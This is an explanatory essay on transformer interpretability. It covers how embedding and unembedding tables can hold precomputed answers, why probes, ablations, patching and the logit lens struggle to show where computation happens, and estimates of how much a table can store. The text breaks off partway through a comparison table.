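# Computation hidden in embeddings and lookup tables rather than in layers

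## How a transformer stores and transforms information, and how researchers look inside it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. It processes the sequence through a stack of layers, and explanations of how a model reaches an answer usually concentrate on those layers. A transformer also contains large tables. One turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer, and another turns the last layer's output into scores. Training sets the entries of these tables along with the model's other parameters, so it can store an answer, or most of the computation needed to reach one, in a table. When the model runs, it then looks up what was stored and has little left to compute. Researchers who examine only the middle of the network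 may find it hard to tell whether the model looked up an answer or computed it there.

### From tokens to scores

A language model should continue the prompt "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this prompt in a made-up two-layer example, which is much tidier than any real model.

The model looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small and public, has about 50,000 rows, and in its largest version each row holds 1,600 numbers. A token such as "Peace" has the same row in every sentence. GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position to this row, and the sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

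Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their vectors, linearly transformed, to the current vector. In the example, one attention head (a layer has several, working in parallel) copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Without that step nothing at "Peace" could depend on "Nobel". The other part, the MLP, transforms each position's vector separately:

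$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, follow earlier work in calling the weights of $W_1$ keys and those of $W_2$ values. Each hidden neuron compares the incoming vector with its key and adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to the match. The function $\sigma$ suppresses poor matches. An MLP can therefore behave much like a lookup table, which returns a fixed entry for a given key. In the example, one neuron responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace", and its value raises the score of "Prize".

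The last step uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which also has one row per token. Each candidate token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its row with the final vector at "Peace". The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities.

Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector at a position is a plain sum. Write $h_0$ for the vector just after the embedding ("layer 0"), and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what attention and the MLP add in layer $k$. After $L$ layers,

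$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}(a_k + m_k), \qquad W_U h_L = W_U h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}(W_U a_k + W_U m_k).$$

The term $W_U h_0$ is the direct path, the part of the embedding's contribution to the score that passes through no attention and no MLP. Most models also rescale the vector along the way. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for a fixed input this rescaling mostly reweights the contributions, so the score can still be treated as a sum of them.

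*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers, where the scores are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token ($W_E$ is the embedding matrix). At best, such a model approximates a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. The same product is the direct path in every larger transformer, where it often covers pairs that more general rules miss. The paper's example is "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. The direct path can produce that completion without the layers. But it depends only on the current token, so at "Peace" it adds the same amount to the score for "Prize" after "Nobel" as after "War and".

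An embedding can therefore reach the output unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads remove earlier content from the residual stream by adding its negative. The layers also take the embedding as input, so it can affect the output through them as well as directly.

### Where a stored answer can sit

A precomputed answer, one that training fixed in the weights, can sit

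- in the embedding matrix, as part of a token's row;
- in the unembedding matrix, whose row for a candidate token determines which final vectors score it highly (in GPT-2, as Dar and colleagues point out, a single matrix does both jobs);
- in the MLPs of the first layers, which can act as a larger embedding table;
- in the MLPs of later layers, where much of the research on factual recall has located facts, with a key that matches the subject and a value that supplies the attribute;
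- in tables that designers add on purpose, such as the n-gram memories of some recent models, which supply a stored vector for the last few tokens.

Attention weights can hold tables too. In one-layer models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could multiply out each head's weights into a table for patterns of the form "A … B C", where an earlier token A changes how likely C is to follow B.

Whether a transformer stores facts in its embeddings or in its MLP changes what the MLP has to do. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied models that must recall several facts, such as birthplace and occupation, about each of many people. If each person's embedding row is an arbitrary label, the layers have to store something for every pair of person and relation. But the row can instead contain the answers, with one block per relation, so that a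 small MLP only has to pass on the block for the relation in question. They proved that a one-layer transformer can work this way, and the small models they trained on synthetic facts learned a similar structure. For a chained question ("Who is the mother of the wife of x?"), the row can hold the whole tree of possible answers, and the layers discard branches. The structure is cleanest when each person is a single token. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models it might appear at intermediate layers instead, particularly for names that span several tokens.

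A table row that contains the answer differs from one that only recodes the input into a convenient form, because a recoding still leaves the layers a step to perform. Suppose a model takes two number tokens and outputs whether their sum is even. No single row can contain the answer, because it depends on both tokens. But each row can include a coordinate that marks its own number as odd or even, so that the layers only have to compare the two marks. If the model only had to output whether one number is even, the same coordinate would be the answer. Whether a table stores an answer or a recoding therefore depends on the question as well as on the table.

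### Present, computed, used

Claims about where a model does something often conflate three things. Information is present at a layer if some decoder can recover it from the residual stream there. The layer computed the information if its own attention or MLP supplied it in a form that the incoming vector lacked. The model uses the information from that layer if later parts of the model depend on it, so that changing it there changes the output.

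The sum above explains why finding information in the stream is weak evidence that a layer computed it. Whatever $h_0$ contains is still in the stream at layer 20 unless some layer has cancelled it, so a successful reading there may only be picking up the embedding. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a classifier for the concept of ambition in Meta's Llama-3-8B reached 87% accuracy on the average of the layer 0 vectors, before any layer had acted.

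For remaining output length, the layers do supply information that the current token's embedding row lacks. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes a separate regression for each layer of Qwen3-4B, predicting how many more tokens the model would produce on school maths problems. The error was high at the embedding, and most of the drop came in the middle third of the network. The layers may not have computed this information, though, because attention can bring in stored information from other positions, and a regression at one position can't separate retrieved information from computed information.

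A variable can also be almost perfectly readable from a model's internal state without clear evidence that the model uses it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined six Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, at eight checkpoints each. From training step 1,000 onward, a linear classifier could read the target variable from the residual stream almost perfectly at every model size. Xun then pushed the residual stream along the direction the classifier had found. The push had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, made it worse in four early ones, and improved it in one. This does not prove that the models don't use the variable, because the best direction for reading it may not be the one that affects later layers.

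### The tools and the claims they support

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. Success supports the claim that the property is linearly decodable at that layer. Failure does not show that the property is absent; *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the presence of information from its linear decodability. A probe can also succeed by memorising word identities, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. This should be easiest at layer 0, where the same token always has the same embedding row. The usual check is a control task, in which each word type gets a random label. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its score on the real ones means little.

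Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with a constant or an average, to see what changes. If the behaviour breaks, the model needed that component on those inputs. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. In a small study, *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) show that a null result can mislead. They gave the model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples of a task, such as capitalising a word. A classifier could identify the task from the last token of the examples with 100% accuracy, yet zeroing the vector at that position in a middle layer did no harm. When they overwrote the vectors at all the example outputs together with vectors from a different task, the model switched to that task in up to 94% of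 trials for one favourable pair of tasks, though the average over 56 pairs was 16.7%. For the favourable pair, the task information clearly mattered and was held in many positions at once.

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run "The Louvre is in", save an MLP's output, insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Inserting vectors from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether they are needed to maintain it. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses a component that handles landmarks in general and treats the Louvre and the Colosseum alike.

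When researchers use patching to look for where an answer is stored, a successful patch shows that the answer passes through that point, but the answer may have originated earlier. In the "Nobel Peace" example, patching the one neuron's output into a corrupted run is enough to restore "Prize", because that output already reflects the correct embeddings and attention head upstream.

Most patching experiments change one site at a time, which can hide interactions between sites. For example, patching a head might move a score by 0.5, but by a different amount after an earlier head is changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, proved that for idealised linear connections, single-site patching cannot distinguish between some rival explanations. It cannot detect differences along 30% of the dimensions of the class they considered with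 two sites, and 71.4% with five. However, when they tested for interactions directly in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

The logit lens reads the prediction that an intermediate vector already implies by applying the unembedding matrix to it, computing $W_U h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. At layer 0 this is the direct path. The method relies on intermediate vectors sharing the format of final ones, so gibberish from an early layer may mean that the format differs, not that information is missing. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. Barez and colleagues regard both lenses as correlational, and warn that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, tends to skip intermediate steps.

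A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim accounts for a behaviour. One search method replaces each connection's value with the one from a corrupted prompt and discards the connection if the behaviour barely changes. To test the resulting circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, that supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient on those prompts, but it doesn't show that no smaller circuit would be. Circuits also seldom account for all of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

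### Why this matters to an auditor

An auditor may have to judge a claim that a model reasons, or that it lacks some piece of knowledge, and the evidence may come only from the layers. Anthropic reports that when Claude gets a multi-step maths problem, the intermediate steps appear inside it in the right order. These readings come from the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an intermediate vector tends to influence later outputs. Barez and colleagues report that the lens is noisy in early layers and most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is weakest where a stored entry would first come in. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses probes on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On a general-knowledge test, the probes could read the final answer from about layer 20 onwards, even before the written reasoning began. On harder science questions, the answer became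 readable much more gradually, which the paper takes as a sign of more genuine computation. That may well be right, but neither pattern shows whether the layers derived the answer or fetched it. Evidence from the layers can also wrongly support a claim that a model lacks knowledge. In the model that Ravfogel and colleagues constructed, the MLP contains no facts about anyone, so an auditor who searched only the MLP's weights would find no trace of birthplaces that the model gives correctly every time.

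## Three small networks that give the same answers from different places

A model can store the same lookup table in its embedding matrix, an MLP or its unembedding matrix, and its outputs can be identical in all three cases. Three networks small enough to check by hand illustrate this. Each takes a token $x$ from 1 to 10 and outputs $x^2$ modulo 11, the remainder after dividing $x^2$ by 11.

| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
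|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Only five answers occur, and each belongs to two inputs that add up to 11. Both 2 and 9 give 4, for example, because $9^2 = 81 = 7 \times 11 + 4$. The whole task fits in a table $T$ with a column for each input and a row for each answer, in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 9:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0&1&1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1&0&0&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0&0&0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

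### Where each network stores the table

Network A has $T$ in its embedding. The vector for token 2 is $(0,0,1,0,0)$, a one-hot code for the answer 4. The layers add nothing, and the unembedding outputs the five coordinates as the five scores.

Network B has $T$ in its MLP. The embedding puts a one-hot code for $x$ in the first ten of fifteen coordinates and leaves the other five at zero. The MLP has one neuron for each of the ten tokens. For example, the neuron for token 2 switches on when the second coordinate is 1 and adds 1 to the coordinate for answer 4. The unembedding reads only the last five coordinates.

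Network C stores $T$ in its unembedding. The embedding is a one-hot code for $x$ in ten coordinates, and the layers add nothing. The unembedding row for answer 4 has a 1 at positions 2 and 9, so its dot product with the embedding is 1 for those two tokens and 0 for the rest.

All three networks give the same five scores for every input, so no test of their outputs alone can distinguish them. None of them squares anything. B's MLP computes the answer in the sense of the previous section, because it supplies the answer in a form that the incoming vector lacked, but it does this by retrieving one of ten stored entries.

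### The same tests on all three

| Test | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained and tested on all ten tokens, any layer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe trained on 1–5, tested on 6–10, at layer 0 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| The same probe after the MLP | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Logit lens at layer 0 | right | blank | right |
| Removing the MLP | no effect | all answers lost | no effect |
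| Swapping two embedding rows | answers swap | answers swap | answers swap |

The linear probe trained on all ten tokens scores 100% on all three networks, so it can't show whether the answer is explicit in the embeddings. It is explicit in A. In B and C the ten embedding rows are independent, so the probe can fit any labels the experimenter chooses, including random ones or the values of $x^3$ modulo 11.

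Holding out tokens makes the probe more informative. In A, tokens 2 and 9 have identical rows, so a probe that has learned the label for 2 gets 9 right too. At layer 0 in B and C, coordinates 6 to 10 are zero throughout training, so a probe that starts with zero weights learns nothing about them and makes the same guess for every held-out token. Each of the five answers occurs once among tokens 6 to 10, so one guess in five is right. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, state that in general, when word types are given random labels, the best possible accuracy is the share of test words whose types appeared in training, plus chance on the others. Here that share is zero and chance is 20%.

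After B's MLP, the vector for token 2 contains two 1s, one marking the token and one marking the answer. The probe divides its weight between them. Token 9 shares only the answer coordinate, so the probe's score for 4 is half as high, but it is still the highest score.

C's score of 20% after the last layer is surprising because the network gets every answer right from the same vector. The unembedding row for 4 includes both 2 and 9, but the probe was trained on 2 and not 9. A probe can therefore fail on held-out tokens even when the vector is sufficient for the answer. It fails when it can't find a rule on the training tokens that carries over to the others, and in C no such rule exists before the unembedding.

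The 20% also depends on the split. If the experimenter instead holds out one token at a time, the score at layer 0 drops to 0% in B and C but stays at 100% in A. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best strategy on randomly labelled words is to memorize them, returning the stored label for a known word and the most common label for an unknown one. With token 9 held out, the answer 4 appears once among the remaining nine tokens and the other four answers appear twice each, so the guess for an unknown token is always wrong. If both 2 and 9 were held out, the probe would fail even in A, because it would never have seen the label 4.

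### Reading the lens and the ablation together

The logit lens at layer 0 multiplies the embedding by the unembedding. In A that product is the identity matrix times $T$, and in C it is $T$ times the identity. Both equal $T$, so the lens can't show which of the two matrices holds the table, but the held-out probe can. A's embedding also erases the difference between 2 and 9, so a probe for $x$ itself could get at most half the tokens right in A, while in C it would get all of them.

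In B the product is zero, so the lens shows five equal scores. The vector still identifies the token perfectly, but the unembedding doesn't use the coordinates that hold that information. A readable result at layer 0 is not always an answer either. In GPT-2, whose embedding and unembedding share one matrix, the lens at the input mostly returns the input token, according to *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens.

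Removing the MLP breaks only B, but this and the blank lens don't prove that B's MLP holds the table. A could be changed so that its answer code sits in five coordinates that the unembedding does not read, and the MLP copies the code into five that the unembedding does read. The lens at layer 0 would then be blank and removing the MLP would destroy every answer, as in B. But the table would still be in the embedding, and a probe trained on 1 to 5 would still score 100% at layer 0. An auditor would need the probe result to tell a layer that supplies an answer from one that only moves it.

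B can also be turned into a network like A. B has no attention, so its MLP only ever receives one of ten possible vectors. Adding the MLP's output for each vector to the matching embedding row, and then deleting the MLP, changes no scores. Every entry in B's column of the table would then match A's. *MemoryLLM* (2026) describes a language model designed to allow this at scale. Its MLPs take the token's embedding as input instead of the residual stream, so engineers can compute their outputs once for the whole vocabulary and store them in a table indexed by token. In an ordinary transformer, attention has usually mixed in information from other tokens before the MLP acts, so no table of single tokens can replace the MLP exactly.

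Swapping two embedding rows, say those of 2 and 3, makes all three networks answer 9 for 2 and 4 for 3. Everything downstream depends on the token only through its row, so the swap amounts to renaming the tokens. The same goes for activation patching at layer 0 in these networks: copying in the vector of token 3 produces the answer for token 3, wherever the table is. An experimenter who reports that "changing the embedding changes the answer" has confirmed that the model uses its input. (In GPT-2 a swap would also exchange two rows of the unembedding, since the matrix is shared, and the result would be harder to read.)

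### What a table of single tokens cannot do

All of this concerned one token. With two tokens, $a$ and $b$, a model might look up a contribution for each and add them, so that the score for an answer is

$$s(a,b) = f(a) + g(b).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ can be any tables at all, of any size. Now let each token be 0 or 1. Then

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = f(0)+g(0)+f(1)+g(1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).$$

Exclusive-or is the function that is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. To represent it, $s(0,1)$ and $s(1,0)$ must both be above some threshold $t$, and $s(0,0)$ and $s(1,1)$ must both be at or below it. Then $s(0,1) + s(1,0)$ would exceed $2t$ and $s(0,0) + s(1,1)$ would not. But the two sums are equal because $s$ is a sum of one term per token, so no choice of tables works. If the model has separate scores for "0" and "1" and picks the higher one, the same argument applies to their difference, which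 is also a sum of one term per token.

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) describes how exclusive-or held up early AI research because linear methods cannot solve it. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, note that additive scores can represent 14 of the 16 functions of two bits, all except exclusive-or and its negation. Logical AND, for example, is true exactly when the sum of the two bits exceeds 1.5. An answer can therefore depend on both tokens even if no component combines them except by adding. Additive scores can even perform ordinary addition. If each candidate sum $c$ gets the score $2ca + 2cb - c^2$, which is a term for $a$, a term for $b$ and a constant, the highest score always goes to $c = a + b$. But additive scores cannot determine whether the sum is odd, because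 that is an exclusive-or problem.

Additive functions become rare as inputs grow. Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical functions of two three-bit inputs, and additive scores fit none of them perfectly.

They also give a way to test a trained model for additivity without opening it up. They run the model on every pairing of the first inputs with the second inputs, and replace each score with

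$$\hat s(a,b) = \text{average over } b' \text{ of } s(a,b') \;+\; \text{average over } a' \text{ of } s(a',b) \;-\; \text{overall average}.$$

This is the closest additive approximation to the model's scores, measured by squared error. For exclusive-or with scores of 0 and 1, every average is ½, so the approximated scores are all ½ and no longer distinguish the inputs. For AND, the approximated scores are −¼, ¼, ¼ and ¾, and a threshold of ½ still gives the right answers.

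Hessel and Lee built the test for models that take a text and an image. On synthetic data that required combining the two, the approximation reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, where chance is 50%. On six of seven real classification tasks, accuracy fell by almost nothing, although the models could combine their inputs and often beat simpler models. An auditor could apply the same test to two tokens or two parts of a prompt. If accuracy stays the same, two separate tables would have been enough for those inputs. The test can't show where in the network such tables are, because any test on outputs would give the same result for networks built like A, B and C.

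### What has to combine the tokens

A single neuron is enough. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) uses the fact that a ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute AND of two bits as $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. It follows that

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. The first two terms could come straight from embedding rows. The neuron contributes only when both bits are 1, and it cancels the total of 2 that the tables would otherwise give. So a model can leave most of the work to its tables and still fail completely without one neuron.

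Attention has to bring the two tokens together before an MLP at one position can do this. If the attention weights are fixed, attention adds no interaction between the tokens. Elhage and colleagues show that in a transformer with attention but no MLPs, freezing the attention pattern makes the output scores a linear function of the tokens. Attention weights that depend on both tokens can combine them without an MLP. For instance, a head could attend more strongly to $a$ when $a$ and $b$ differ, and copy a constant signal from that position.

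Such combinations also have limits, which Elhage and colleagues found in trained one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because "in" or "at" affects how much attention the head gives to "keep", but what the head adds to the scores from "keep" depends only on that word.

A table indexed by pairs of tokens can compute exclusive-or with only four entries. The model combines the tokens when it forms the key. The n-gram memories in some recent models do this outside the attention and MLP layers, so the proof rules out only tables indexed by single tokens.

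*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives a trained example in which the layers have to combine the inputs. A two-layer transformer received a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and had to predict the next row. Under one of the rules, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. Fixing any one of the three leaves an exclusive-or of the other two (or its negation), so additive scores cannot give the rule. The test results were much like those for network B. The logit lens recovered the answer at most 3% of the time at the embedding and after the first layer, and 100% of the time after the second. Linear probes could partly read the neighbours' values after the first layer, but their accuracy on the answer itself rose from chance to 98.4% only after the second. Zeroing the first layer cut the transformer's accuracy by 79–87%, and zeroing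 the second cut it by 100%.

These results show where the combining step happens, but not whether the model uses a formula or a stored table of eight patterns. Gray withheld one of the eight from direct supervision and found that many models still learned it, because mistakes on it caused errors in later predictions that did count in training. That indirect signal could have taught the model either a missing table entry or a general rule. Gray also fitted a polynomial to the model's behaviour, with a term for every combination of the three cells. The fit was perfect, but a polynomial with eight coefficients can match any rule on eight patterns. The large coefficients on products of cells do confirm that the scores are not additive. Gray's claim is about the function that the model computes, not about a unique circuit for it.

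A trained network may not have a unique circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then enumerated its sub-networks. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, 535.8 assignments of logic gates to neurons were consistent with each sub-network's activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether. The number of explanations rose steeply with network size, and fell when they trained one network on several functions at once.

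Networks A, B and C have no spare capacity, so their construction fixes where the table is. The toy networks of Méloux and colleagues did have spare capacity, as do language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that multiple valid circuits persist in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies language models from three families. It takes groups of neurons that an ordinary intervention study would report as responsible for an answer and tests every subset. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

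## Estimating how much an embedding table could hold

Before searching an embedding table for stored answers, an auditor can check whether they would fit by comparing the number of bits needed to specify them with the number the rows can hold. This calculation can sometimes rule out the table or the layers as the source of the answers, but it can't show that the answers are in the table.

Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 4,096 people, such as who a person's mother, wife, teacher or boss is, and each answer is another of the 4,096. Storing one answer takes 12 bits, because $2^{12} = 4096$, so storing all four relations takes 48 bits per person. In general, storing $R$ such facts about each of $N$ subjects takes $R \log_2 N$ bits per subject, provided that no fact helps to predict another.

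A row of $d$ numbers with 16 bits each can hold at most $16d$ bits. Trained models store much less. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) measured about 2 bits per parameter in small models that had memorised random facts. At that rate, one of the 1,600-number rows in the largest GPT-2 would hold about 3,200 bits, which is enough for some 266 answers of 12 bits and many times more than the 48 bits. But a row is also used for other things, such as helping to predict ordinary text, so having room for an answer isn't evidence that the row contains it.

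### Where the figure of 2 bits comes from

Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random triples of subject, relation and object, with a separate token for each entity. They searched for the smallest embedding dimension at which a model could recall every triple. In the largest test, with 49,920 triples and 16,640 entities, 19 dimensions were enough.

Those facts amount to about 700,000 bits, and the model had about 321,000 parameters, or 2.2 bits per parameter. Only 4,617 of the parameters were in the layers. Even if each of these held 32 bits, the layers could store less than 150,000 bits, so most of the facts must be in the table. Counting establishes this without a probe or an ablation, but it can't show whether the model relies on the table at the input or at the output, because these models, like GPT-2, use one matrix for both.

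The table makes up most of the model only when there are many entities. In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied how they were spread across entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, 6 dimensions were enough, and the table made up 99% of the parameters. With 144 entities and 64 relations, the model needed about 46 dimensions, and the table made up about 27%. That is about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second. At such rates, the second table could hold less than a third of the facts, so the layers probably held the rest. An auditor therefore has to count the rows for the subjects in question as well as the numbers in each row.

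Careful training achieved two bits per parameter, but this isn't a limit. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found about 2 and 3.6. The result also depends on how thoroughly the training settings are searched. With a thorough search, the dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, $N$. When the search covered only the learning rate and batch size, the dimension grew roughly as $N^{0.75}$. An auditor should therefore doubt that the table stores the answers if they need more than a few bits per parameter, and rule it out only if they need more bits than the parameters hold at full precision.

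### How a small MLP can read one answer from a row

An embedding table's capacity is useful only if the layers can extract the right answer from it. Ravfogel and colleagues give each relation its own block of the row, which lets a small MLP extract the right answer for any set of facts in which no two subjects share an answer for the same relation.

Each of the $N$ possible answers gets a code, a vector of $6\log_2 N$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$. For 4,096 answers, each code has 72 entries, so its dot product with itself is 72. The codes can be chosen so that the dot product of any two different ones is at most 54. A code's highest dot product is therefore with itself, which lets the unembedding identify it.

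The row for subject $i$ is a stack of the codes of its $R$ answers, followed by a zero. The row for relation $j$ is zero everywhere except for the number $j$ at the end:

$$x_i = \begin{pmatrix} v_{g_1(i)} \\ \vdots \\ v_{g_R(i)} \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_j = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \vdots \\ 0 \\ j \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $g_\ell(i)$ is the answer for subject $i$ under relation $\ell$, and $v$ is its code. The stack is the same as a sum of $R$ attribute vectors, each of which is non-zero in its own block only. Attention adds the two rows together, so that a single vector contains all the subject's answers and the number of the relation. The MLP then computes, for each entry $v$ of block $\ell$,

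$$\text{ReLU}(v - 2|j-\ell|) - \text{ReLU}(-v - 2|j-\ell|).$$

In the block the question is about, $\ell = j$, so the expression subtracts nothing and returns $v$. In every other block, it subtracts at least 2 from a number that is at most 1, so both terms are zero. The sum over all blocks is therefore the code of the right answer.

The construction needs an embedding dimension of

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1,$$

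which is 289 for four relations and 4,096 subjects, and an MLP whose width is also of order $R \log N$. Doubling the number of subjects adds only six dimensions per relation. The table still grows with the number of facts, because every new subject needs a row, and the total number of parameters is similar to that of a model that stores the facts in its layers. But the layers stay small, and fetching a row takes much less computation than running a wide MLP.

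If the rows are fixed random vectors, the layers must store all $NR$ facts instead. Earlier work that Ravfogel and colleagues cite proves that on the order of $NR$ layer parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) adds that random rows suit this storage better than exactly orthogonal ones. With random rows, the number of facts can approach the number of parameters.

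### What training produces

A proof that a solution exists doesn't show that training finds it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with between 2 and 16 relations. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall of all 16 relations, which is 192 bits per subject in 128 numbers. The formula gives 1,153 dimensions, far more than the model needed, so it is a better guide to how the requirement grows than to its size. When they froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained everything else, the model needed 512 dimensions.

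The gap widens with the number of subjects, $N$. In tests with eight relations and up to 32,768 subjects, the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy grew with $\log N$ when the embeddings were learned. With frozen embeddings and an MLP of fixed width, it grew roughly in proportion to $N$. When the MLP's width was instead set to four times the dimension, its parameter count grew with the square of the dimension, and the dimension needed grew roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, as expected if the layers store the facts.

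The learned rows also contained the answers in a readable form. For each relation, the experimenters fitted a linear map from a subject's row to the vector of its answer, then tested it on held-out subjects. With enough dimensions, the map was nearly perfect for learned embeddings and at chance for frozen ones. The test is demanding because each answer belongs to exactly one subject under a given relation, so the held-out subjects' answers never appeared as targets during fitting. A probe that chooses among known labels would therefore fail, just as it does on network A when both 2 and 9 are held out, but a map that predicts the answer's vector can succeed if the rows encode all answers in the same way.

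To check that the MLP held no particular facts, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network and invented a new set of random facts. They used the fitted maps to calculate each subject's row under the new facts, then overwrote the old rows. The MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly without retraining. In networks trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance.

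Errors from an overfilled table also follow a pattern. With 16 relations in only 48 dimensions, the model was right 59% of the time. In 84% of its errors, it gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, like naming a person's employer when asked for their teacher. Random errors would do this 0.37% of the time. Many such errors give an auditor some reason to suspect that several answers share a row, but the pattern isn't conclusive, because a network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy also made 39% of its errors this way.

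### Weaker evidence from pretrained models

The main obstacle to extending these results is that the signal at layer 0 is weaker in real language models. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps from a subject's vector to the unembedding row of the answer's first token in five pretrained models with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters. They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always ranks first and ½ if it always ranks second. For facts about people, the average was 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually in the second half of the network. The other four categories, such as companies and films, also scored lower at layer 0.

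Even the 0.44 may overstate how much the table stores about individuals. The relations included gender, country of birth and main language, which can often be guessed from a name. A row for "Giovanni" could encode a link to Italian without any facts about a particular Giovanni. Results on a benchmark built from Wikipedia fit this reading. At the best layer of three models, the right answer ranked first about 85% of the time for the languages a person speaks, but only 30–40% of the time for their place of birth.

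Names also complicate the capacity calculation, which assumes that each subject has its own row. Most names span several tokens, each of which appears in many people's names, so no single row can hold one person's facts. The layers have to combine the tokens before the model can give the right person's birthplace.

A smaller experiment suggests that depth and tokenization explain part of the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model from scratch on sentences that stated the same kinds of real facts, with one token per word. The model memorised almost all of them. For held-out subjects, a linear map ranked the right answer first 71% of the time at layer 0 but only 52% of the time after the layer. They argue that the rate drops because the layer's output at the subject's position has to predict the next word of the sentence, which is usually not the answer. When each entity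 had a single token, the success rate rose above 97%. So real facts can end up in the embedding matrix, at least in a shallow model, but it is still unclear how much this happens in a model with dozens of layers.

### Questions that chain several facts

Answering "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" takes two steps, or hops. With four relations and three hops, there are $4^3 = 64$ chains from each subject. If a subject's row had to store all 64 final answers at 12 bits each, it would need 768 bits, compared with 48 bits for one hop.

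These 768 bits contain no new information, because the one-hop facts about everyone already determine every chain. Storing them is still useful because a transformer fetches embedding rows only for the tokens in its input. If the question doesn't mention x's wife, the layers can identify her but can't fetch her row to find her mother. Either x's row must already contain the final answer, the layers must contain a second copy of the facts, or the model must write the wife's name as a token, as in chain-of-thought, and then fetch her row.

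Ravfogel and colleagues give a construction for each option. For 4,096 subjects, four relations and three hops, their formulas give these sizes:

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | Neurons that look up or select |
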